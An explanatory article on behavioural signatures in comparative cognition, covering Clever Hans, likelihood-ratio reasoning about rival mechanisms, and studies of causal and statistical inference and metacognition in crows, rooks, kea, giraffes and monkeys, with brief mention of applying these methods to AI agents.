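# Behavioural signatures of cognitive capacities in animals and artificial systems

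## What a behavioural signature is and why passing a test is not enough

A behavioural signature is a pattern in the behaviour of an animal, person or machine that narrows down which inner process could have produced it. The pattern may be a characteristic mistake, a limit, a bias, or a way of applying old learning to new problems. Researchers look for signatures when they want to know whether a subject plans, reasons about causes or keeps track of what it knows, and cannot tell from its brain or circuitry. The idea comes from comparative cognition, the study of how different species take in, process and act on information. Researchers now also apply it to artificial systems.

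They go to this trouble because success says little about how the subject succeeded. The standard example is a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904, Berlin newspapers reported on Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten had apparently taught to count, add, read, spell, recognise musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. The philosopher and psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled a panel of 13 experts, known as the Hans Commission. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* reports that the panel found no sign of trickery. The panel was right about that, as von Osten believed Hans had these abilities, and Hans also answered when other people asked the questions.

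In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described tests of the horse Hans that varied only whether the questioner knew the answer. In 49 tests, the experimenters showed Hans a numeral on a card that no one else present could see, and he tapped the right number 8% of the time. In 42 tests when the questioner knew the numeral, he was right 98% of the time. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. He got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated each sum and knew the answer themselves, he got 29 of 31 right.

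Even these controls could let cues through. Hans gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, a better score than in the other blind tests, but his keeper was standing nearby and happened to know the days for those four.

Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Smaller ones, which may have let him peer over the edge, had given much less clear results. With the large blinders, Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 tests where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 where he could. So he needed to see something, and Pfungst found out what it was by watching von Osten. After posing a problem, a questioner would bend slightly forward without meaning to, and Hans would start tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped.

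In one series that Pfungst printed, the questioner had not seen the numbers, and Hans tapped 14 for an 8, 8 for a 4, 9 for a 7, 17 for a 10 and 9 for a 3. A horse waiting for a stop signal that nobody could give would tend to overshoot like this, whereas a poor counter should miss in both directions. Hans did stop short in some other tests, so the overshooting does not prove much by itself. But his accuracy depended on the questioner's knowledge, and that settles the matter, because addition does not get harder when the person asking has not worked out the sum.

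### One behaviour, many mechanisms

Hans is an extreme case of what Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call the many-to-one mapping problem: several different cognitive processes can generate the same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives a milder example, crows that drop nuts onto roads. The crows may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may have been dropping nuts from a height since long before there were cars, and roads happen to be hard. Seeing a crow eat a cracked nut doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it is consistent with both. It would help to know whether crows drop more nuts when a car is coming.

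The usual alternative to explaining behaviour by a sophisticated capacity is associative learning, in which experience strengthens or weakens links between stimuli, or between actions and their outcomes. In classical conditioning, a dog that salivates at food comes to salivate at a bell that has regularly accompanied the food. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an act make it more or less likely. For example, a cat opens a puzzle box by accident, gets the food inside, and over many trials opens the box faster and faster. Operant conditioning would be enough to explain Hans, because a horse that gets food for stopping at the jerk of a head, but not for tapping on, can learn when to stop without doing arithmetic. Starzak and Gray, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complain that one can construct an associative account after the fact for every experimental result.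 "Association" also may not name a single mechanism. The philosopher Mike Dacey treats it as an abstract filler term that many processes could implement, so association and reasoning could both contribute to the same behaviour.

When two explanations fit the data equally well, comparative psychologists have traditionally used a rule from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Morgan's canon tells them to prefer the explanation that appeals to "lower" psychical faculties over the one that appeals to "higher" ones. Many people read this as a preference for simplicity, and philosophers such as Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick have criticised it on that reading. It is often unclear what makes a faculty lower, and different kinds of simplicity can favour different explanations. For example, one general ability that explains ten results may be simpler than ten learned rules that explain one each.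 According to Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich, Morgan himself explicitly rejected simplicity as a criterion. He argued instead that higher faculties are rarer because they evolve from lower ones, and that one's choice of explanation should allow for that. On this reading, the canon is a claim about which explanation is more likely before the experiment, and a good enough experiment can outweigh it. Experiments on crows have done much to provoke a separate dispute about whether association should be the default explanation.

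### The signature-testing proposal

On either reading, the canon matters only when the data fit more than one explanation. The 2022 paper by the comparative psychologists Alex Taylor and Amalia Bastos and the philosophers Rachael Brown and Colin Allen is about collecting data that rule out more explanations. It contrasts two kinds of experiment. A success test measures whether the subject solves the problem. In a signature test, researchers look for patterns that would differ depending on which candidate mechanism is at work. Taylor and colleagues want researchers to collect "the full range of information processing patterns including errors, limits, and biases". An acceptable hypothesis then has to account for all of these patterns.

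They define a signature broadly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as any pattern of evidence that constrains the set of hypotheses about the phenomenon in question. A signature is weakly or strongly diagnostic depending on how much it constrains them. Success on a task can therefore be a signature too, if some of the candidate mechanisms would have failed. The two kinds of test differ in the reason for choosing the task. A success tester chooses it because it seems to require intelligence, while a signature tester chooses it because the rival explanations predict different results.

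Research on number in pigeons offers a useful contrast with Hans. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) describes a study that trained pigeons to select pictures of one, two and three shapes in ascending order, then tested them with sets of up to nine. The pigeons ordered the new sets correctly, which they could not have done from a memorised list of pictures. They also showed a distance effect, responding more quickly and accurately when the two numbers were further apart. Bastos and Taylor take this effect as a signature of representing numbers on an ordinal scale. A bird that had memorised each picture would have no particular reason to confuse seven with eight more often than two with eight. The inference needs some care, because pictures with similar numbers of shapes may also look alike in other ways, such as how much of the picture the shapes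 cover.

Signature testing also guards against accepting one explanation merely because another has been ruled out. An experimenter may rule out association and conclude that the animal reasons as people do, but this follows only if those are the only two options. The mistake is easy to make because, as Amanda Seed and colleagues have noted, researchers often define complex cognition "by exclusion", as whatever conditioning and hardwired action patterns cannot easily explain. Similarly, anyone who thought that trickery and arithmetic were the only possible explanations for Hans's answers would have taken the Hans Commission's finding of no trickery as good evidence for arithmetic, although neither explanation was correct.

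The idea is older than the 2022 paper. In a conference abstract, *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor (2015) argued that a century of success testing had produced much debate but little progress, because an animal that solves a problem need not have used the mechanism a human would use. He counted only limits, errors and biases as signatures, a narrower definition than the later one, and named causal reasoning and metacognition (monitoring one's own knowledge) as the areas to try first. He also said that Alan Turing's work on machine intelligence had inspired him. A 2016 crow study from his group repeats this claim, citing Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and Taylor's own 2014 review of crow cognition. The connection to Turing seems fairly loose. In Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their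 written answers. The judge can learn from an odd mistake, but the game tests whether the machine can pass as a person and does not test rival mechanisms against each other. Bastos and Taylor point to a closer parallel in strong inference, a method in which researchers set up rival hypotheses and design experiments to eliminate some of them.

Researchers who study artificial systems have the same problem. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn that psychological tests built for humans can make an AI system appear to have capacities it lacks and can also miss capacities it has, so they recommend the methods of animal research. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of ten behavioural tasks, scores AI agents on 39 signatures of human behaviour. It classes 33 of these as capacities because a normative model, which describes how the task ought to be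 done, predicts the same pattern that people show. An agent that reproduces one of these patterns is therefore also performing well. The other six are biases, where people depart from the norm or have a preference that no norm demands, such as responding in kind in repeated games. In the cases that could be tested, the agents reproduced the capacity signatures 31% of the time and the bias signatures 66% of the time.

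An agent can look rather human in its biases while failing at much of what people do well. *CogArena* therefore bases claims about ability on the capacity signatures and treats the overall average as an overestimate. But when a capacity signature coincides with good performance, a simpler mechanism might perform just as well. Whether an error or a success is evidence of a capacity depends on what the rival explanations would have predicted.

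### Choosing a signature

To find a behavioural signature, a researcher has to specify the capacity, list rival explanations, derive what each explanation predicts, identify where the predictions differ, and check that the subject can perceive and do what the test requires. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016) followed these steps in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* with New Caledonian crows, a species well known for using tools.

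The puzzle was a box containing a platform held up by a magnet, with meat on top. In an earlier experiment by von Bayern and colleagues, crows that had learned to push the platform down with their beaks went on to drop stones onto it through a tube, with no training in stone dropping. This looked like insight, a term too vague to give specific predictions, so Neilands and colleagues tested a more definite explanation, that the crows understood force. On this account, a crow learns from pushing that the platform gives way under pressure, and it knows that a heavy falling object will also press on the platform. On the rival account, the crow learns only that contact makes the platform drop, and it recreates that contact with any available object.

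Both accounts predict that crows will drop stones, so success does not show which account is right. But a crow that understands force should prefer heavy objects, while a crow that goes by contact should have no preference. Neilands and colleagues call this lack of preference the weight inattention error. To look for it, they set out blocks of the same size that weighed either 15 grams or 1 gram, with a different colour for each weight. Only the heavy blocks could bring the platform down.

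Only two of twelve crows dropped anything. One dropped light blocks 22 times and heavy blocks 12 times over ten trials. The other dropped a single light block, got no reward and never dropped another. Neither showed a preference for the heavy blocks.

This would mean little if crows could not feel the difference between the blocks, or could not help choosing the light ones. Neilands and colleagues therefore trained the birds that had not completed the test, including the one that had given up after a single block, to drop stones for food, and then offered them the coloured blocks again. They picked the heavy block first in 125 of 140 choices, so they could tell the weights apart and act on the difference once they had some experience of dropping things. In an earlier check, the crows as a group had shown no general preference for either kind of block.

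Two birds is a small sample, and both were juveniles. Neilands and colleagues conclude only that crows can discover stone dropping without understanding force. An adult crow, or one with more experience of pushing things, might still have paid attention to weight.

Researchers can easily neglect to check what the subject can perceive and do, and this check can overturn a result. Bastos and Taylor describe a task in which the experimenter visibly moves a reward from a place where the animal has found it before to a new one, and the animal has to resist searching the old place. A comparison of 36 species used this task to measure self-control. New Caledonian crows do badly at it, but after training in following human hands they do about as well as great apes, so their difficulty was apparently in following the experimenter's hands. Bastos and Taylor want researchers to first run a simple baseline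 task that any subject should pass if the apparatus and procedure suit it, so that failure in the real test is evidence that the subject lacks the capacity.

### How much a pattern tells

"Weakly" and "strongly" diagnostic can be given a number. The diagnostic strength of a pattern is a likelihood ratio:

P(pattern | capacity) / P(pattern | rival)

The numerator is the probability of seeing the pattern if the subject has the capacity and uses it in the task. The denominator is the probability of seeing it if the rival mechanism is at work. A ratio of 1 means that the pattern favours neither. A ratio above 1 favours the capacity, and a ratio below 1 favours the rival. The crows' neglect of weight, for example, gives a ratio below 1 when the capacity in question is an understanding of force. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the observation (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior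 odds) multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose that a researcher starts with even odds between a capacity and one cheaper mechanism. All the figures here are invented.

| Observation | Probability if capacity | Probability if rival | Ratio | Probability of the capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject succeeds | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Subject shows the error pattern | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 92% |
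| Subject does not show the error pattern | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 30% |

Success on the test is almost no evidence of the capacity, because subjects using the rival mechanism succeed nearly as often as subjects with the capacity. The error pattern is strong evidence because the rival mechanism hardly ever produces it, even though subjects with the capacity show the pattern less often than they succeed. The pattern's absence is weaker evidence against the capacity, since subjects with the capacity also fail to show it four times in ten.

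Repeating a weak test usually adds little evidence, because the successes are rarely independent. If they were independent under each mechanism, ten successes with a ratio of 1.2 each would give a combined ratio of about 6.2 and a probability of 86%. But a cue that gives the right answer once will probably give it again, so after the first few successes, another is about as likely under either mechanism and its ratio is close to 1. This is why Hans's long record of correct answers was such weak evidence, and why a few dozen questions to which nobody present knew the answer provided much stronger evidence.

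The calculation also assumes that the list of mechanisms is complete. Suppose there is a third mechanism that the researcher did not think of, and that it also produces the error pattern with probability 0.6. Give all three the same prior probability of one third. After the error pattern appears, the probability of the capacity is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05 + 0.6) = 0.48

or 48%, where the two-way comparison gave 92%. The newcomer gets another 48%, and the original rival is left with 4%. The error pattern still counts 12 to 1 against the rival on the list. Against the mechanism that was missing from it, the ratio is 1 and the pattern counts for nothing.

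Neilands and colleagues faced a similar problem with their crows. After setting aside explanations based on force, they still had three explanations for the stone dropping. The crow may poke a block into the tube as if it were a tool, find it too short and let go. It may have an abstract notion of contact as something that goes with reward. Or it may understand that contact causes the platform to collapse. All three explanations fit the crows' neglect of weight about equally well, so distinguishing them requires some other behavioural pattern.

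Bastos and Taylor recommend combining several signatures for this purpose. In the invented example, suppose a second pattern has probability 0.5 under the capacity and 0.1 under each of the other two mechanisms, and is independent of the first pattern given the mechanism. If the subject shows both patterns, the probability of the capacity goes back up from 48% to 82%. In a real study, researchers would have to justify figures like 0.5 and 0.1, and the difficulty of doing so is one of the harder objections to the approach.

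## Causal and statistical reasoning in crows, rooks and kea

An animal that reasons about causes uses some knowledge of how things work, for example that solid objects block each other or that unsupported ones fall. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, contrast this with learning which events go together. An animal could learn to look for food under fruit trees on windy days without knowing that wind shakes branches. Its success in finding fruit wouldn't show whether it knew this, so researchers change how a problem looks but not how it works, or the other way round, and see which kind of change affects the animal's behaviour.

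### Rooks and the two-trap tube

The trap tube is a transparent horizontal tube with food inside and a hole, the trap, in its floor. In the original version, the animal has to push the food out with a stick without losing it in the trap. Few capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees managed this, even after dozens of trials. To find out whether the successful ones understood the trap, experimenters turned the tube upside down, so the trap was on top and could not catch anything. The animals kept avoiding it, and several researchers concluded that the animals had only learned a rule about how the trap looked. But Seed, Hanus and Call point out that an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so even one that understood the trap might carry on out of habit. Stopping would not have proved much either, because the animal might have relied on some visual cue that disappeared when the tube was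 turned over.

Rooks belong to the crow family but do not usually use tools in the wild. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks*, Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006) gave eight rooks a tube with two holes, and the bird had to choose which way to pull the food. In tube A, a black disc closed the bottom of one hole, so food pulled that way fell in and stayed there. The other hole had its disc at the top, so food slid over it and out of the end of the tube. Tube B had the same trap, but its other hole had no disc, so food dropped through and the bird could pick it up underneath.

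Four birds started with tube A and four with tube B. Seven of the eight learned to avoid the working trap, taking 30 to 140 trials. The experimenters then swapped the tubes, and all seven solved the new one immediately. The birds had therefore not learned a rule that worked only for their first tube, such as "pull towards the hole with the disc on top". But a bird could solve both tubes by avoiding any hole with a disc at the bottom, without knowing that the disc stops the food.

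Tubes C and D removed this cue. Each had the two previously harmless holes, one with a disc on top and one open. In tube C, bungs blocked both ends, so the bird had to pull the food away from the disc and let it drop through the open hole. Tube D had open ends but lay flat on the shelf, where the bird could not reach food that dropped through the open hole. It had to pull the food across the disc and out of the end. A bird that learned to pull towards the disc, or away from it, would solve one tube and fail the other.

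Each of the seven birds had 20 trials on each tube. Six performed at chance on both tubes, and one, a female called Guillem, solved both.

Luck is unlikely to explain her success. If passing a tube means making at least 15 correct choices out of 20, a guessing bird would pass about 2% of the time, and at least one of seven guessing birds would pass both tubes about 0.3% of the time. She could have learned a new rule for each tube within the 20 trials, although none of the birds had learned the first tube in fewer than 30. The 2006 paper describes her result as suggestive evidence of sophisticated physical cognition, but acknowledges that she may have abstracted a rule rather than understood unobservable forces.

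We can infer less from the failures of the other six, because small changes to a task can greatly affect performance. Girndt and colleagues gave chimpanzees a table with a trap in it and two rakes already in position, one of which would drag the food into the trap. The chimpanzees chose at chance in their first ten trials. With a single rake that they had to place themselves, 80% raked from the correct side on the first trial. Some equally incidental feature of tubes C and D may have caused the rooks to fail.

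Chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows have produced similar results. Seed and colleagues tested eight chimpanzees on a box version of the two-trap problem they could work with their fingers, and one passed the equivalents of both tubes C and D. The experienced chimpanzees then quickly solved a new version that differed in size, shape, colour and material, while all but one of a group of inexperienced chimpanzees failed to solve it in 150 trials. Three of six New Caledonian crows learned the two-trap problem and then solved the trap table, which looks quite different.

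An experiment with strings tested simple association more directly. Six chimpanzees and six bonobos chose between two strings tied to food, one whole and one with a 5 cm gap in the middle. Five chimpanzees and three bonobos learned to pull the whole one. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the experimenters stuck a whole and a broken string on top of it, directly above the real ones. This cue looked almost the same as the original and predicted the food just as well, but no ape solved this version in 100 trials. An animal that simply learns which sight goes with food should have managed both versions. Seed, Hanus and Call conclude that apes, and at least some crows and rooks, pick up properties such as solidity and continuity, although they leave open how the animals represent them.

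### Could association explain Guillem?

The philosopher Marta Halina (2022), in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, argues that a powerful enough form of association could explain even Guillem's success. Simona Ginsburg, Eva Jablonka and others have described such a form, called unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can associate new combinations of stimuli and actions, connect events separated in time, and build new associations on top of old ones. Its proponents believe that almost all vertebrates have it, as well as some arthropods and cephalopods.

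Such an animal could associate almost anything with anything else, so it needs a way to ignore most of what it perceives. Ginsburg and Jablonka suggest that it builds a generative model, an internal model that predicts what its senses will register next. When a prediction is wrong, the animal either revises the model or looks for evidence that fits it. Errors from reliable signals change the model much more than errors from noisy ones.

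Halina applies this to the rooks. Young birds of the crow family spend a lot of time handling objects. In their experience, solid things never pass through each other and unsupported things always fall, whereas barriers come in every colour. Their models should therefore include solidity and support and leave out colour. When a bird with such a model sees tube C, it can predict that the food will stop at the bung and fall through the open hole, although it has never seen this tube. The same account applies to the apes and the strings. In the apes' experience, pulling a real string with a gap in it has always failed, whereas a gap in a string stuck to a lid has never predicted anything. So the experiment that provides the clearest evidence against simple association is not evidence against unlimited associative learning.

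If anything, the account predicts more success than the rooks showed. Halina notes that it makes the six failures more puzzling than Guillem's success, since all seven rooks presumably had plenty of experience with solid objects.

It is also not obvious that this explanation is a rival to causal reasoning. As Halina acknowledges, the theory of the brain behind it, predictive processing, is well known as an account of how agents learn causal models of the world. If Guillem used a model in which solid barriers stop food to decide which way to pull, many people would say that she reasoned about causes, using knowledge she acquired by association. Halina suggests that a hybrid of this kind may be the right account. It can be tested, because a bird that learned about solidity and support from experience should do worse if it grew up with few objects to handle.

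Halina thinks comparative psychologists should stop treating association as the null hypothesis, which researchers must reject before considering anything more sophisticated. Many do treat it this way, and would respond to Halina's argument by looking for a harder task that unlimited associative learning cannot explain. But a statistical null hypothesis is typically that there is no effect or difference, while "the rook solved the tube by association" is a claim about what caused the bird's behaviour, just as "the rook solved it by reasoning" is. If the two explain the evidence equally well, calling one of them "null" is no reason to prefer it.

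Elliott Sober has offered a better reason to favour association. If a rook's evolutionary relatives produce some behaviour through a certain mechanism, that is evidence that the rook does too. Unlimited associative learning is apparently widespread among vertebrates, and there is no comparable evidence for causal reasoning. Halina grants that this may make association the better of the two explanations. But shared ancestry only changes the prior odds. It doesn't make the tube tasks any more diagnostic, and there are more than two explanations to choose from. For example, the 2006 paper suggests that Guillem may have been able to reason about solidity but not about gravity, since young children seem to be able to have one of these abilities without the other. Halina concludes that researchers should add to the list of hypotheses and collect patterns of errors and limits that would distinguish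 between them.

### Crows that ignored weight

Neilands and colleagues tested whether the stone-dropping crows described earlier ignored weight, which would be evidence against an understanding of force. Only two birds dropped blocks without training, and the one that kept going dropped 12 heavy blocks and 22 light ones.

The persistent bird's score is worse than it looks. Each trial ended when the food came out, and only a heavy block could release it. She got the food in ten trials, so she must have dropped at least ten heavy blocks, whether or not she understood that weight mattered. A crow that understood this could have dropped ten heavy blocks and no light ones.

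As a control, Neilands and colleagues trained the other eleven birds, which then strongly preferred the heavy blocks. Three scored ten out of ten straight away. To pick the heavy block first every time, they presumably had to recognise it by its colour, which they could have learned by handling the blocks before the experiment.

The persistent bird had completed the test, so she never had the training used in this control. The evidence that crows can act on weight therefore comes only from the other birds, although she made nearly all the errors. The trained birds had also practised with stones that were always heavy enough to work, so they may have preferred the heavy blocks because these felt like the stones, without understanding why weight matters. The control still shows that these birds could act on weight, but their choices are not evidence that crows learn about force.

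Two birds also provide very little evidence about how common it is for crows to ignore weight when they invent stone dropping. Even if three quarters of all crows that invent stone dropping attended to weight, a random sample of two would include none of them about 6% of the time. The second bird adds little because it dropped only one block, a light one, and even a crow that always attends to weight could make one mistake.

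More birds invented stone dropping in the earlier experiment by von Bayern and colleagues, perhaps because of how they were trained. Those birds learned to collapse the platform by putting their beaks into a short tube, whereas Neilands and colleagues removed the tube during this stage. A crow that understands force should not need practice with the tube, but a crow that solves the task in some simpler way might. However, two of the three successful birds in the earlier experiment grew up in captivity and may have been less distracted by watching for danger, which complicates the comparison. One crow in that experiment also dropped a feather down the tube. This could have been play, but Neilands and colleagues now think that it reflected a limit in what the bird understood.

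Later work makes it less likely that New Caledonian crows simply have no grasp of weight. In an experiment by Jelbert and colleagues, the crows inferred which of two objects was lighter by watching them move in the breeze from a fan. So crows can apparently judge weight by eye, and the two that invented stone dropping may have had this ability but not applied it to a problem they were solving for the first time. *Do kea parrots infer the weight of objects from their movement in a breeze?* (2024) repeated the experiment with kea, parrots from the mountains of New Zealand. The kea approached the two objects at random whether the fan was on or off, but once they had handled the objects, they dropped an incorrect one in only 5 of 480 trials.

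### Kea and the jars of tokens

Statistical inference, in this research, means using the make-up of a population to predict what a sample from it will be. If someone reaches into a jar of mostly black tokens without looking and closes their hand on one, an observer who makes this inference expects the token to be black. Human infants can do this, and they also take into account a barrier that keeps some of the objects out of reach and a person's habit of picking one kind of object. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, treat these abilities as three signatures and looked for all of them in six kea. "Domain-general" inference can combine different sorts of information, in this case about quantities, physical obstacles and people.

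The kea could exchange black tokens for food, while orange tokens were worthless. An experimenter took one token from each of two transparent jars and hid one in each closed hand, and the bird chose a hand. In the third experiment, two experimenters each sampled from one jar. The table shows the number of black and orange tokens in each jar, and how many birds chose correctly more often than chance in their first 20 trials.

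| Test | Better option (black : orange) | Other option | Strategy that would fail | Birds above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite mixtures | 100 : 20 | 20 : 100 | None of those at issue | 3 of 6 |
| Equal black | 20 : 4 | 20 : 100 | Pick the jar with more black | 4 of 6 |
| Equal orange | 57 : 63 | 3 : 63 | Avoid the jar with more orange | 6 of 6 |
| Barrier, equal black on top | 20 : 4 above, 20 : 36 below | 20 : 20 above and below | Judge by the whole jar | 6 of 6 |
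| Barrier, equal orange on top | 20 : 20 above and below | 4 : 20 above, 36 : 20 below | Judge by the whole jar | 5 of 6 |
| Biased sampler | 55 : 55, biased person | 55 : 55, unbiased person | Judge by the jars alone | 3 of 6 |

The first three tests address quantity heuristics, rules of thumb that use the number of tokens of one colour and ignore the proportion. In one test, both jars contain 20 black tokens, so a bird that picks the jar with the most black tokens can only guess. Another puts 63 orange tokens in each jar, so that avoiding the jar with the most orange tokens doesn't help. Capuchin monkeys appear to use this kind of avoidance rule. Four of the six kea performed above chance on both tests.

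For the barrier tests, the experimenters divided each jar halfway down so that a hand could reach only the tokens above the divider. Both jars held 40 tokens of each colour in total, so a bird that ignored the barrier would see no difference between them.

In the third experiment, the kea first watched two people who always drew black tokens. One looked into a jar of 10 black and 100 orange tokens and picked out the black ones. The other drew without looking from a jar of 100 black and 10 orange. The birds therefore had the same experience of reward with both people. When both people moved to evenly mixed jars, a bird that had understood the difference should have preferred the person who had been picking out black tokens. Three birds did, with scores of 17, 17 and 15 out of 20. The other three scored between 10 and 12, as expected if they judged by the jars alone. None of the three successful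 birds had earlier preferred either person.

The evidence for relative quantity that Bastos and Taylor describe as conclusive excludes each heuristic used alone, but not a combination of them. In the first three tests, the better jar always has at least as many black tokens as the other jar and no more orange ones. A bird that likes black tokens, dislikes orange ones, and adds up its likes and dislikes would pass all three without comparing proportions. It would also pass the barrier tests if it looked only at the tokens near the top of the jar, where the hand goes in. This would require little of the birds, which had already learned that black tokens bring food and orange ones do not.

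Experiments on great apes provide a harder test of this point. Valone (2024), in *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals*, describes one in which apes chose between a sample from 12 preferred and 3 non-preferred foods and a sample from 100 preferred and 400 non-preferred. The first population has a higher proportion of preferred items but far fewer of them, so liking the preferred food favours the second population, while disliking the other food favours the first. All four species chose correctly. An ape could still have done this by adding up its likes and dislikes for the items in each population, but only if it disliked the poorer food strongly enough. In Bastos and Taylor's tests, a kea could have chosen correctly this way with any dislike at all.

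Training also complicates the kea results. In the first two experiments, the kea practised each test until they chose correctly in 17 of 20 trials, which took an average of 120 trials on the first test. The primates in earlier studies had no such practice. Bastos and Taylor argue that the extra trials would only have strengthened whatever strategy a bird was already using, but feedback can also change a parrot's strategy. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022) describes an African grey parrot, Griffin, who had to name an object drawn from a 3:1 mixture. At first he mostly named the more common object. Always naming it would have been right 75% of the time. With feedback, he moved towards naming each object about as often as it came up, which is right only 62.5% of the time.

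However, the kea's scores did not rise over the first 20 trials of a test, and the birds did well on their first attempts. Learning within a test does not easily explain those first choices, although they could reflect what the birds had learned in earlier tests.

### Tokens between the fingers

Three months after the paper appeared, Bastos and Taylor's *Addendum* (2020) reported that the kea might sometimes have seen a token between the experimenter's fingers. The birds might therefore have been getting the answer from the experimenter, as Clever Hans did. Three people reviewed videos of all 720 trials. They could see both hands well enough to check in 432 trials, and in 10 of those the bird might have seen a token's colour. Bastos and Taylor removed these 10 trials or replaced them with later ones.

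The other 288 trials could not be checked. Bastos and Taylor assumed that the same share of them, about 2.3%, had gone wrong, and removed or replaced seven at random. The number of birds above chance stayed the same in every test. Across all tests, the birds were right on 25 of their 36 first attempts, down from 26. They then repeated the random removal five times. In one run, a bird in the biased-sampler experiment dropped from 15 out of 20 to 14 out of 19, leaving two successful birds instead of three.

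The third signature depends most heavily on this simulation. For five of the six birds in the biased-sampler experiment, including the two that scored 17, no trial could be checked on video. But a few glimpses of the token would not be enough to produce such scores, since a bird that guesses whenever it doesn't see the token would have to see it in about 70% of trials to average 17 out of 20. For that to happen, the experimenters would have to have been far more careless in the unchecked trials than in the ones on video.

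Bastos and Taylor also ran a new control for cues such as posture and breathing. Both jars held 55 tokens of each colour, and the experimenter always drew a black token from one and an orange token from the other. If the kea could read the experimenter, they should have found the black token. None of the six beat chance, and together they were right in 65 of 120 trials. This is good evidence against a consistent cue from the experimenter's body, but weaker evidence against glimpses of the tokens in the original experiment, because the experimenters now knew about the problem and may have held the tokens more carefully.

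### Giraffes and later tests

The closest follow-up, *Giraffes make decisions based on statistical information* (Caicoya, Colell and Amici, 2023), tested four giraffes at Barcelona zoo with pieces of carrot, which they liked, and courgette, which they liked less. The first three tests and the barrier tests used the same quantities as for the kea. A giraffe passed if it chose correctly in 17 of 20 trials, and had up to four sessions to do so. All four passed the first three tests, in ten of the twelve cases in the first session. The kea needed almost four sessions per test on average to reach the same standard, though they may have found tokens harder to deal with than food.

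Only one giraffe passed the barrier tests, while five of the six kea had done well on them. Caicoya and colleagues suggest that giraffes may be less able to combine different kinds of information. But the kea had some training with barriers beforehand and the giraffes had none, so the difference in results may come from the procedure.

The giraffe study controls for smell and experimenter cues better than the kea study. The experimenter deliberately took a piece of courgette from the container with the higher proportion of carrots. A giraffe relying on the proportions in the containers should then choose the hand with the courgette, while one relying on smell or cues from the experimenter should choose the other hand. The giraffes chose the courgette in 63 of 80 trials. When they could use only smell, they found the carrot in 26 of 48 trials, close to chance.

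Caicoya and colleagues conclude that statistical inference does not require a brain that is large relative to body size and may be widespread. The control shows convincingly that the giraffes used what they saw in the containers, but not that they compared proportions. The quantities were the same as in the kea study, so a giraffe could also succeed by adding up likes and dislikes. If many species pass these tests, it may be because the tests are easier than they seem.

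Valone still regards the kea results as the strongest evidence of statistical inference outside mammals. A more recent study of monkeys, *Are Tonkean macaques able to make intuitive statistical inferences?* (2026), raises a different problem, which is that earlier experiments did not control for the total number of items. An animal might be attracted to the fuller container, or prefer the emptier one because the draw seems more predictable. For the kea, the better jar was the emptier one when both jars held the same number of black tokens, and the fuller one when both held the same number of orange tokens. A constant preference for fuller or emptier jars therefore cannot explain success in both tests, though it could have raised the scores in one and lowered them in the other.

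Jars with equal proportions but different totals would help settle whether kea use proportions. A bird that uses proportions should have no preference between a jar of 80 black and 20 orange tokens and a jar of 8 black and 2 orange. A bird that adds up the value of the tokens, and likes black as much as it dislikes orange, should choose the fuller jar. If the colours are reversed, it should choose the emptier one.

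## Metacognition in monkeys

The kea and giraffes had to make a choice on every trial, even when they did not know which option was right. An opt-out test also lets the subject decline a trial, either for a smaller but certain reward or to avoid the penalty for a mistake. A subject that mainly declines trials it would have got wrong may be monitoring its own uncertainty, which is one kind of metacognition. Researchers have used such tests with many species, and more recently with language models.

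*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020) describes a test of one of the earliest subjects of metacognition research, a dolphin. The dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used this third paddle most when the tone was close to 2100 Hz, and on those trials it also slowed down and wavered between the paddles.

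J. David Smith, who led that study, and his colleagues later gave monkeys a similar test using visual density. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) analyses the results of one rhesus macaque, Murph. On each trial, he saw a box of lit pixels at one of 60 density levels. He earned food for answering "sparse" to the lower 30 levels and "dense" to the upper 30. A wrong answer led to a timeout, a period without trials. A third response let him decline the trial and move to the next one without food or a timeout. Over about 3,000 trials, Murph declined most often near the boundary between levels 30 and 31, where the judgement was hardest. People often show the same pattern, and they say they declined because they felt uncertain.

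### Declining without monitoring

A simple threshold model produces this pattern too. Suppose that Murph's impression of the density, x, equals the true level, s, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. He answers "sparse" if x is below a lower cut-off a, answers "dense" if x is above an upper cut-off b, and declines if x falls between them. The probability that he declines is then

P(decline) = Φ((b − s)/σ) − Φ((a − s)/σ)

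where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. When Smith and colleagues fitted two cut-offs to Murph's responses, they got 27.1 and 34.2. If we assume for illustration that σ is three levels, he should decline 75% of trials at level 30, 24% at level 25 and 1% at level 20.

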